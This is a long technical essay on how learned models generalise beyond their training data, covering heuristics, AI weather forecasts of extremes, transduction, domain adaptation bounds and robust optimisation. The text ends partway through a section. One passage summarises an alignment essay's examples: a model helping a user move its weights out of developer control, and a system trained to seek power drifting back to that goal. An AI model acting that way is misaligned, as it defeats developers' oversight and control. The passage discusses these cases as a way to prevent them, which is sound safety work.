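Research on human judgement offers evidence that strongly biased rules can beat more flexible ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review many such cases. One is how fielders catch a high ball. A fielder can watch the ball while running and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. They then arrive where the ball comes down without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. The rule is useless for almost anything except interception, but it does not depend on how fast earlier balls were. A narrow rule can therefore work well beyond the cases someone has practised on.

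Researchers have tested a rule called take-the-best more thoroughly. It uses yes-or-no facts, called cues, to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure. If the question is which of two cities has more inhabitants, one cue might be whether a city has a football team in the top league.

Take-the-best first ranks the cues by validity. To find the validity of having a top-league team, we look at all pairs of known cities in which only one city has a team, and calculate the share in which that city is larger. If there are 50 such pairs and the city with the team is larger in 40 of them, the validity is 0.8. To compare two cities, take-the-best goes down the ranking, stops at the first cue that only one of them has, and picks the city that has it. For example, being a capital might rank first, having a team second and having a university third. If neither city is a capital and only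 one has a team, take-the-best picks that one, even if only the other has a university.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues, in 1999. They used 20 datasets, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, and fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other. Regression was the most accurate on the half used for fitting, with 77% correct against 75% for take-the-best. On the other half, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, got 69%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, and the other two methods 7.7. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists who guessed the result in advance usually expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points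 worse than regression.

They explain the result by splitting the error of a prediction method into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit a method to many samples from the same source, its bias is the gap between the true function and the average of the fitted functions. Its variance is how much the fitted functions differ from that average. Noise is the variation in the data that no method can predict. A rigid method tends to have high bias and low variance, and a flexible one the reverse.

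Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting polynomials to samples of 30 days of London temperatures. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the sampled days better, but polynomials of degree 4 best predicted the other days. In an artificial example where the true curve had degree 3, polynomials of degree 2 predicted better than those of degree 10, although no polynomial of degree 2 can match the true curve.

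Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues depend on each other. A more careful version ranks each cue by how useful it is once the earlier cues have failed to decide. This version fits known data better, but on the question about cities it predicted new cases less accurately than take-the-best. Rival methods that learn such dependencies, including decision trees, also did worse than take-the-best at every size of training sample. But the advantage depends on the environment. In an artificial one with unrelated cues, the more careful version did better, even though take-the-best had no bias there.

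These results support targeted heuristics less than they may appear to. The new cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the tests measured learning from few examples, not performance under distribution shift. Take-the-best is also hardly domain-specific, since it uses the same three steps for cities and schools, and most of the domain knowledge is in the choice of cues. The argument about variance probably does apply to out-of-distribution cases, though. Flexible curves fitted to different samples disagree most beyond the last data point, where no data constrain them. A rigid rule avoids this disagreement, but it can still be consistently wrong.

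Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, dispute that ignoring information is ever an advantage in itself. In Bayesian learning, a prior states how plausible each hypothesis is before the data arrive, and a strong prior takes a lot of data to overturn. They proved that certain Bayesian models turn into take-the-best and tallying as the prior becomes infinitely strong. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, where the prior has no influence. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either extreme, so giving uncertain information less weight was better than ignoring it.

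In the earlier results, heuristics seem to have beaten regression because their assumptions roughly matched the environment. A general method with similar assumptions, applied a little less strictly, could do better still. But someone still has to find the right assumptions, and how strictly to apply them depends on how much data there is.

### Weather records and unseen storms

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between systems built from domain knowledge and systems that learned from data. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while the newer ones are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. The neural networks are now often more accurate on average, so much of the argument has moved to record-breaking weather, where one might expect the laws of physics to hold and learned patterns to fail.

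A 2026 evaluation by Zhang and colleagues supported this expectation. Learned models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records occur and how extreme they are, especially for heat. Other comparisons conflict with this result, including one from 2024 in which Olivetti and Messori found that learned models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts the two results and attributes such conflicts partly to differences in data, models, definitions of an extreme and measures of success.

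Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison by Zhang and colleagues was unfair. Learned models that give a single forecast are usually trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If 34 and 40 degrees are equally likely, the best forecast by this measure is 37. The model will therefore not forecast a new record when the existing one is 39, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. The physics model in the comparison produces one possible course of the weather, which will sometimes overshoot and sometimes reach the record. Evaluating forecasts only on days when a record occurred favours the model that sometimes overshoots.

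Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give the probability of each outcome. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using temperatures over land during 2022. They included the ECMWF ensemble both with and without a standard statistical correction for its known errors. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

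| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The uncorrected physics ensemble also forecast too few records. They occurred 1.48 times as often as it forecast, compared with about 0.97 times for WeatherNext2. The corrected ensemble forecast too many, with a ratio of 0.72. Still, a simple correction for one model's known errors closed more than half of the gap between the physics ensemble and the best learned one on the Brier score, and all of the gap on missed records.

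The single-forecast models may also have been better than they looked. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares how much information such forecasts carry after allowing for the bias that comes from predicting averages. Two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings across temperature, wind, rain and air pressure, and the ranking changed little up to record-breaking levels.

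This evidence counts against the claim that learned models fail as soon as the weather leaves the range of past observations, but it is weaker evidence about weather far outside that range. The results of Wessel and colleagues cover one year and one kind of extreme. The records they studied are also local. A temperature that breaks the July record in London would be ordinary in Seville, so a model's training data may include plenty of similar weather from elsewhere. The learned models also relied partly on physics, because they started each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, which physical models help to produce.

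In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. They removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from one version's training data, and for other versions removed only those in the North Atlantic or only those in the western Pacific. They tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, but the versions trained on strong storms from other oceans had some success in the ocean whose strong storms had been removed.

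These experiments are fairly consistent. Learned models can generalise from strong events in one place to strong events in another, but this one could not predict the behaviour of a much stronger storm from weak ones. It was a single, older model, and newer ones might do better. If the finding holds, domain knowledge is most useful where the training data contain no similar events from any location.

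### Whether physical law is a targeted heuristic

Whether this supports targeted heuristics depends on how one classifies the laws of physics. A weather model is targeted in one sense, since specialists built it only for the atmosphere. Some parts of it are even narrower. For example, clouds are smaller than the model's grid cells, so developers approximate their effects with formulas. They tune these formulas to observations, and the formulas may not hold in a different climate.

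The equations of motion at the centre of the model, by contrast, describe air and water in storms of any strength, and people also use them for aircraft wings and the atmospheres of other planets. They rule out whole classes of hypotheses, such as any in which energy comes from nowhere, as firmly outside the training data as inside it.

Distinguishing two kinds of domain knowledge may be more useful than arguing about the label. Some of it describes how the cases are produced, and it should survive any shift that leaves this process unchanged. The rest describes regularities in past cases, such as a model's usual error in a certain valley, which a shift can break. Knowledge of the first kind is the best argument for supplying structure by hand, but it is scarce. There are no known laws like the equations of motion for film reviews or for the requests people send to a language model. The LessWrong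 sceptic could add that discovering the laws of physics took a great deal of general reasoning, so a system that depends on people to supply them hasn't solved the problem itself.

### Finding and patching failures

Even when nobody knows the underlying law, developers can look for failures and fix them. In this version of the argument, no single heuristic has to generalise far, because developers keep broadening the training data until it covers nearly all the cases that matter.

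*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on how to make AI systems' ethical judgements hold up in new situations, illustrates generalisation with a network that learns to recognise forks. If it trains on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but has training examples on both sides. If it trains on forks with three to five tines, a fork with six is outside the training range but otherwise familiar. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several respects. The remedy is to add such edge cases to the training set and decide in advance how the network should classify them. Developers should also vary irrelevant features, such as lighting and background, so that the network learns to disregard them.

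For a language model, the edge cases would be decisions such as whether to help a user who argues convincingly that the model's weights should leave the developer's control. Ordinary chatbot training contains few such decisions. The essay proposes generating many of them in varied settings, and suggests that they might help even as a small proportion of the training data. It also warns that the approach could seem to work at first and then fail when it matters most, partly because a patch may conflict with the rest of the training. A system trained mostly to seek power, and only at the end to describe itself as a helpful assistant, might reason its way back to seeking power.

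The more common objection is that unforeseen cases never run out. How serious this is depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose a system fails in 1% of cases, and its developers permanently repair each kind of failure the first time they see it. If there are 100 kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 cases, the failure rate will fall to about 0.007% after 50,000 cases. If there are a million kinds, each occurring once in 100 million cases, the developers will have repaired only about 500 after 50,000 cases, and the system will still fail in 0.9995% of cases.

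The developers can find out roughly which situation they are in. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1953 that the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases so far. After 50,000 cases, about 3 kinds of failure will have been seen exactly once in the first example and about 500 in the second. The estimate holds only while the cases come from the same distribution. If the system gets new users or new tools, a long period without new failures is weak evidence about the next month.

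The calculation also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of failure. If each repair in the second example fixed 10,000 related kinds, the failure rate would fall as quickly as in the first. That depends on whether the system uses the added cases to learn a rule about forks with six tines or a better idea of what a fork is. Patching is therefore more promising for a learner that already generalises fairly well than for one that needs a separate patch for every gap.

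## Whether ignoring most of the space helps to choose a hypothesis

Developers who patch failures or build in domain knowledge usually know something about where people will use their system, which may also make it easier to choose a hypothesis. The LessWrong sceptic was right that not caring about 999 wrong hypotheses doesn't help anyone find the right one, but the hopeful commenter had suggested ignoring inputs, not hypotheses. A hypothesis gives an answer for every input, so a learner can't discard it just because most inputs don't matter. But if two hypotheses differ only on inputs that don't matter, the learner doesn't have to choose between them.

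### Grouping the hypotheses that fit

Suppose a learner has to assign beetles to species A or B. It trained on European beetles, and 1,000 rules fit that data perfectly. People will use it only in Japan, so Japanese beetles are the target region. Two rules belong to the same group if they give the same answer for every Japanese beetle, even if they disagree about Australian ones, and k is the number of groups. The learner now only has to find a rule in the right group.

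If all 1,000 rules give the same answers for Japanese beetles, k is 1 and there is nothing left to choose. If every two rules differ on at least one Japanese beetle, k is still 1,000, so ignoring Australia doesn't narrow the choice.

Between these extremes, the learner needs some Japanese beetles that an expert has identified. A short argument gives a number that is always enough. Take a group of rules that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of Japanese beetles. The chance that it is right about m beetles picked at random is at most e^(−εm), a step that *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (2023) also uses. There are at most k such groups, so the chance that any of them survives is at most k·e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

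m = (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε

identified beetles. (When k is 1 the formula doesn't apply, because there is no wrong group to rule out.)

With ε = δ = 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of choosing a rule that is right about at least 95% of Japanese beetles. This takes 102 identified beetles for 8 groups and 199 for 1,000. So if ignoring Australia reduces 1,000 rules to 8 groups, it roughly halves the number of beetles the expert must identify. Each further halving of k reduces that number by only about 14, because it grows with the logarithm of k.

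The bound assumes that one of the 1,000 rules is right about all Japanese beetles, that the expert makes no mistakes, and that the identified beetles are a random sample of those the system will be used on later. If no rule is perfect, and the learner only has to come within 5 percentage points of the best one, a similar argument gives about 4,600 beetles for 8 groups and 8,500 for 1,000. But a learner that can choose which beetles to send to the expert may need far fewer. If each answer rules out half of the remaining groups, 3 beetles are enough for 8 groups and 10 for 1,000.

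A small target region doesn't guarantee a small k, because k depends on how much the rules disagree in that region. With two possible answers, 10 beetles can be labelled in 1,024 ways, so they may be enough to distinguish all 1,000 rules. The sine curve and the polynomial that matches it up to π differ by only about 0.02 at x = 3.5, so for most purposes they are one group if nobody needs predictions beyond that. At x = 2π they are far apart, so a target region containing only that point separates them. The hopeful commenter's remark is therefore right when the rules that fit the training data differ mainly outside the target region, but the size of the ignored space doesn't show whether they do.

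If the learner has no labels from Japan, it can't use the training data to choose between the groups, since all 1,000 rules fit that data perfectly. More European beetles could rule out some of the rules, but only ones that are wrong about European beetles too. The choice among the rest depends entirely on inductive bias.

### Adding up the weights

A learner can express its inductive bias by giving each rule a weight, equal to the probability that the rule is right given the training data. Suppose only four rules are left, with weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. For a certain Japanese beetle, the first rule gives the answer A and the other three give B. A learner that picks the most probable rule and applies it will answer A, which has a 30% chance of being right according to these weights. A learner that adds up the weights of the rules behind each answer will choose B, which has a 70%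 chance.

Ignoring the other differences between the three B rules adds no evidence and leaves the weights unchanged, so the sceptic is right that it teaches the learner nothing about Japanese beetles. But it can still change which hypothesis the learner chooses, and here it more than doubles the expected accuracy.

The gain depends on how good the weights are. If the learner's bias favours rules that happen to work in Europe for the wrong reasons, the totals will be misleading. The best grouping also depends on what counts as success. Suppose the system has to classify a whole collection of beetles without a mistake, and the three B rules disagree about other beetles in it. Then there are four groups again, and the rule with weight 0.30 has the best chance of getting the whole collection right.

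### Learning from places that don't matter

Data from a region can be useful even if predictions there don't need to be right. Suppose somebody wants to know the value of a quantity only at x = 10. They know that the quantity is a linear function of x, and that each measurement has independent noise with variance s². If they measure y₀ at x = 0 and y₁ at x = 1, the line through the two points predicts 10y₁ − 9y₀ at x = 10. This prediction has variance 100s² + 81s² = 181s², so its typical error is more than 13 times the noise in one measurement.

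Now they add a measurement at x = −10, where nobody needs a prediction. In general, the variance of a fitted line's prediction at x = 10 is

s² · (1/n + (10 − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where n is the number of measurements and x̄ is the average of their x-values. With measurements at −10, 0 and 1, x̄ is −3 and the sum is 74, so the variance is (1/3 + 169/74)s², or about 2.6s². The typical error is now only 1.6 times the noise. To do as well with measurements at 0 and 1 alone, they would need about 70 at each.

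This works only if the same line holds at x = −10. Suppose the quantity equals x for positive x but is 0 for negative x. Then the measurement at −10 will be about 0 instead of −10, and the fitted line will on average predict about 1 at x = 10, where the true value is 10. More measurements at −10 would not correct this error.

Including the misleading measurement may still be better than leaving it out. If s is above about 0.67, the three-point line has a smaller average squared error at x = 10 than the two-point line, because the two-point line is so sensitive to noise. In this set-up, a measurement at −10 helps as long as its average is within about 15s of the true line.

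Training broadly can help even when a model has a narrow purpose. Newspaper articles can teach a language model grammar that it also needs for contracts. But articles that use "consideration" to mean careful thought could mislead the model, because in English contract law the word means something given in return for a promise. A developer who knows the target region still has to work out which relations from other data also hold there.

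### Vapnik's advice

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards solving the one at hand. In machine learning, this means using transduction, which predicts the answers at given test points directly, instead of induction, which first forms a rule for all points. The learner that added up the weights followed Vapnik's advice, because it never decided which of the four rules was true.

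*PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) points out that transduction and learning a complete rule are essentially equivalent when there is a single test point and the rule may take any form. A method that can answer any one question already amounts to a rule, since one can run it again for each new input. Transduction is therefore not always easier, even though a complete rule contains far more than a few answers. The equivalence can fail when the learner has to answer many questions together, or when its rule must have a particular form.

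Even a large set of test points adds little in the standard model of learning, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), which assumes that training and test cases come independently from the same unknown distribution. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) describes how to turn a transductive method into an inductive one. When a new case arrives, the learner hides the labels of half the training examples, mixes the new case in with them, and gives the whole batch to the method as its test set. The new case comes from the same source as the others, so the method does as well on it as on a real test set, but with only half the training examples to learn from. The learner can make its own test set because the training inputs already show roughly what the test inputs will be like.

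Learning theory's worst cases support this. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, note that in some of the hardest PAC problems, the learner already knows the exact distribution of inputs. It could generate any number of unlabelled examples but would do no better than a learner that ignored them.

Dughmi also compares PAC learning with a stricter form of transduction, in which an adversary chooses a labelled dataset and the learner has to predict one label, hidden at random. For example, the adversary might draw a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides and mark 100 points as inside or outside it. A learner that picks any rectangle that fits the 99 visible labels can be wrong whichever label is hidden. One that picks the smallest can be wrong only if the hidden point is one of at most four that fix the rectangle's sides, so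 its error is at most 4%. All these rectangles fit the visible labels equally well, so the difference in error comes entirely from the learner's bias.

When some hypothesis fits the data perfectly, as here, this form of transduction and PAC learning need about the same number of examples. When none does, earlier proofs left open, except for two classes, whether transduction needs more by a factor of about 1/ε, which is 20 at ε = 0.05. *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction* (Dewasurendra, 2026), a recent preprint, gives a proof that the gap is at most logarithmic for any number of classes. The learner in the proof ignores about a quarter of the labels it is given. The hidden case is then a random member of a large block of unused cases, so the usual arguments about unseen data apply.

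These equivalences hold only when the test cases resemble the training cases or are drawn at random from the same dataset. European beetles don't show what Japanese ones will be like, so a list of the Japanese beetles should help the learner more than a list of further European ones. Theory offers some support for this when an adversary controls the test cases.

In online learning, the learner classifies one case at a time and is told the right answer after each. Suppose the true rule is that beetles longer than some length t belong to species A. An opponent who chooses each beetle's length after seeing the learner's earlier guesses can force a mistake on every beetle, by always choosing a length that the earlier answers don't settle. But if the learner sees the lengths of all 10 beetles at the start, there are only 11 groups of rules to consider, one for each place where t can fall in the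 ordered list of lengths. If the learner follows the majority of the groups that are still possible, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 3 mistakes. With 1,000 beetles, it makes at most 9 mistakes, compared with the 1,000 that the opponent could force if the learner didn't see the lengths in advance.

*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) gives the general version of this argument. For n known test points, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to v·log n, where v is the VC dimension of the set of rules, meaning the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for rules that compare a length with t.

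The gain has a limit when the opponent can make the list as long as it likes. Chase and colleagues prove that an opponent that can force d mistakes on the best ordinary learner can still force a number proportional to √d on a learner that sees the whole list. For some sets of rules, seeing the list reduces the number of mistakes to about √d, and for others it doesn't help at all. Fixing the questions beforehand doesn't help a deterministic learner unless it sees them, because the opponent can simulate the learner and prepare the worst possible list.

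Montasser and colleagues study an adversary that slightly alters each test input, for instance by changing some pixels in a photograph. The known inductive methods for this setting need a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension. They found a transductive method for which the number grows only linearly. The method looks for a hypothesis that is correct and stable around the training examples and stable around the altered test inputs, which are unlabelled.

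The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the transductive guarantee is weaker. If the adversary can move each input by a certain distance, the guarantee compares the learner only with the best hypothesis that could withstand moves of twice that distance. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether transduction is easier here or whether better inductive methods just haven't been found yet.

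Following Vapnik's advice doesn't always improve predictions, even in work he co-wrote. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) tested a transductive method on 100 handwritten digits, each a 2 or a 7. It made 5 mistakes, while an ordinary support-vector machine, a common inductive classifier of the time, made 1. They designed their method to give the best measure of confidence rather than the fewest mistakes, and 100 digits is a small test. Still, the result illustrates how a method can address the right question with a worse bias.

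### A bound on the error in the target region

The grouping argument used labels from the target region. Without them, developers can still limit how badly a hypothesis might do there, if they are willing to make an assumption. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for every hypothesis h in a given set,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

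Here S is the source distribution, which the training cases come from, and T is the target distribution. The errors ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases that the hypothesis h gets wrong. Developers can estimate ε_S(h) from labelled source data.

The middle term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the disagreement between two hypotheses can change from source to target. Each pair of hypotheses in the set disagrees on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases, and the term is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. Estimating it requires only unlabelled cases.

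The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the set can achieve. If λ is large, no hypothesis works well on both, and there is no reason to expect that one chosen on the source will work on the target. Developers can't measure λ without labels from the target, so they have to assume it is small.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and wants to use it for a new user. The filter gets 5% of the current users' email wrong. The two filters whose rate of disagreement changes most disagree on 4% of the current users' email and 24% of the new user's, so the middle term is the difference, 20%. The best single filter would get 2% of the current users' email and 3% of the new user's wrong, so λ is the sum, 5%. The bound on the error for the new user is then 5 + 20 + 5 = 30%, though the actual error may be much lower.

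To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint filter, the one that achieves λ. On the new user's email, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most 20 percentage points more often than on the current users' email. On the current users' email, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

Like the grouping argument, this bound ignores differences on which the hypotheses agree. If no filter in the set uses length, for example, the middle term doesn't increase just because the new user writes much longer emails. The term is large if filters that agree about all the current users' email disagree about the new user's, which is the case where more than one group is left. But the bound is often too pessimistic, because it takes the worst pair in the whole set, including filters that fit the training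 data badly.

It is looser still when developers have to estimate the middle term from samples. Ben-David and colleagues then add a term for sampling error,

4 √( (2v ln(2u) + ln(2/δ)) / u ),

where u is the number of unlabelled cases from each place and v is again the VC dimension. With v = 10 and δ = 0.05, this adds 57 percentage points for 10,000 unlabelled cases from each place, and 7 points for a million. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting it.

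If the new user marks some messages as spam, the company can train on a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on the new user's email and 1 − α on everyone else's. For any filter, this weighted error differs from the error on the new user's email by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). In the example, this bound is 12.5 points at α = 0.5. At α = 1 the difference disappears, but the filter learns only from the few messages the new user has marked.

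Like the person measuring at x = −10, the company must choose between a little relevant data and more data that may mislead. Ben-David and colleagues use the sizes of the two datasets, the distance between the two places and the complexity of the set of hypotheses to calculate the weight that minimises their bound. In their experiments on classifying texts as favourable or unfavourable, intermediate weights did better than using only one source or weighting every example equally.

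### What unlabelled data can't replace

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask which assumptions a learner needs when it has labelled source data but no target labels. They consider three: that the unlabelled source and target inputs are similar, that some hypothesis in the set works well on both, and that the right answer for a given input is the same in both. Many methods rely on the last, known as the covariate shift assumption. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for any learning algorithm, even combined with one of the other two. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that if either of the other two is missing, the error can exceed one half with probability greater than one half.

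An example shows why similar inputs matter. Suppose two rules agree about all European beetles but give opposite answers for every Japanese one. Whichever rule is true, the learner sees the same labelled European beetles and the same unlabelled Japanese ones, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction about a Japanese beetle is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The learner's error rates on Japanese beetles under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. This holds even though each beetle has a fixed species and the set of rules the learner chooses from contains a perfect one.

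An example of the other case is a street with houses numbered from 1 to 100, where all the odd-numbered houses have gas heating and none of the even-numbered ones do. A learner trains on the odd side and then makes predictions for the even side. It can consider only rules that split the street at some number and predict gas either above or below the split. The two sides are almost identical under these rules, because any stretch of the street contains nearly the same number of odd and even houses. Each house also has a fixed answer. But no rule in the learner's set works for both sides, and because it has seen only houses with gas, it will predict gas everywhere and be wrong about every even-numbered house.

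Developers often try to correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues prove that this reweighting can greatly improve the result in one task and ruin it in another that looks the same to the learner. So even with a large sample of target inputs, a developer can't always tell from the data whether to reweight.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, almost all of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, and the learner needs only as many labelled source examples as it would without any shift. Since unlabelled examples are often much cheaper, knowing what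 the target inputs look like can help a lot if the assumptions hold.

A learner can also use the target inputs to find out where it shouldn't answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow the target inputs to be anything, including inputs that an adversary picks after studying the classifier, but let the learner abstain. They assume that the right answer for each input stays the same and that the learner's set of hypotheses contains the true one.

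Suppose the true rule labels a number positive if it lies in some interval. If the training data include positive examples, the learner can avoid all mistakes by answering only where the data leave no doubt. It abstains in the gaps next to the outermost positive examples, where the ends of the interval must lie.

If all the training examples are negative, the interval must fit into one of the gaps between them, but the examples don't determine which. The learner can abstain in any gap that contains more than, say, five test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. It will then make at most five mistakes. It needs access to the test inputs to identify the gaps where it should abstain.

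For larger sets of hypotheses, Goldwasser and colleagues use an algorithm called Rejectron. It first trains a classifier in the ordinary way. Then it looks for another hypothesis that agrees with the classifier on almost all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until it finds no more of these hypotheses. In the beetle example, this would mean searching for a second group and abstaining from a choice between the two.

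In ordinary learning, the error falls roughly in proportion to v/n, where n is the number of training examples. The guarantee is weaker when test inputs can be arbitrary. Goldwasser and colleagues can guarantee only about √(v/n) for the sum of two rates, mistakes on the test inputs and abstentions on inputs like those in training, and they prove that no method can do much better. If v/n is 1/100, that is about 10% instead of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

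Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple variant of Rejectron on handwritten letters. This variant decides where to abstain without using the training labels. The classifier had trained only on lower-case letters, but the test set also contained capitals. The method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

When target cases are very different from the training cases, the guarantee allows the learner to reject most or all of them. The proven limit on the rejection rate for target cases is the rate for ordinary cases plus the total variation distance between the training and target distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If no Japanese beetle resembles any European one, the learner can reject every beetle in Japan and still meet the guarantee.

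## Methods that aim at a known target

A learner that declines to classify every Japanese beetle makes no mistakes in Japan, but it is useless there. Developers who need answers have to assume more about the target region. Some methods need only a rough description of the possible shifts, while others start from the exact problem to be solved. A method that uses more information about its target can usually do better there, but it can fail badly if that information is false.

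### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can work with very little information. The developer describes a set of distributions that might occur in use, then trains a predictor to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this set the ambiguity set and define it as a family of distributions consistent with whatever is known.

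If the set is too wide, the predictor becomes too cautious to be useful. Suppose a developer thinks the earlier curve might continue beyond π as either a sine or the polynomial. At 3π these give 0 and nearly 800, so the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is about 400, which is badly wrong in both cases. A developer who knew that the curve repeats could drop the polynomial and predict 0. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the example of power grids, where too large a set may lead planners to build things nobody needs. A set that is too small may leave out what actually happens.

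In classification, too wide a set can make robust training pointless. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied sets containing every distribution within a certain f-divergence of the training distribution. (The f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ.) One can imagine an opponent who gives some training cases more weight and others less, up to a limit δ. If only the share of mistakes counts, the opponent's best move is to add weight to all the cases that the classifier gets wrong. With one common measure, the chi-squared divergence, a classifier whose ordinary error is e then has a worst-case error of

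e + √(δ · e(1 − e)),

or 100% where the opponent can make it that high. With δ = 1, an ordinary error of 10% becomes 40%, and 20% becomes 60%. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, the classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, so robust training picks the same classifier as ordinary training.

Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergences in general. They also prove a similar result for the smoother measures of error that developers use in training, if the learner can choose any function. They blame both the width of the set and the way classification counts mistakes, and they propose assuming some structure in how the distribution can shift.

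Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, reach a related conclusion about estimation from corrupted data. They argue that DRO's excessive caution comes from using it without assuming any particular form for the unknown distribution, and isn't inherent to the method. A developer who can justify such an assumption can use a smaller set of distributions.

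Knowing which feature is spurious is another way to narrow the ambiguity set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the ambiguity set contains every mixture of them. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so the worst mixture is always a single group. Training therefore minimises the error on whichever group is currently worst.

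Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly on average but only 60.0% in the worst group, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, both methods got 41.1% right in the worst group. The network had fitted essentially every training example, so group DRO had almost no training error left to reduce, even in the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on the birds and 88.3% on the celebrities, though its average accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than that of full ordinary training.

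Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it prepares a model only for changes in the proportions of those groups. If all the training photographs show birds by day, no mixture of the groups contains a bird at night.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes training a predictor to do well with a chosen probability on a new domain, meaning a source of data such as a hospital. This avoids the excessive caution of optimising for the worst case. A developer who chooses 90% in effect ignores the worst tenth of hospitals. The method works only if the training hospitals are representative of later ones and there are enough of them. Data from two hospitals, for example, is not enough to estimate what the worst tenth looks like.

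### Extrapolating the differences between domains

Mixing the training domains never produces anything more extreme than those domains. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) assumes that future domains will differ in the same ways as the training domains, but perhaps by more.

One test of methods that aim at a known target uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The learner must predict whether a digit is below 5. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a learner that uses only shape can get at most 75% right. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

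| Rule | Error in domain 1 | Error in domain 2 | Error in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Use shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

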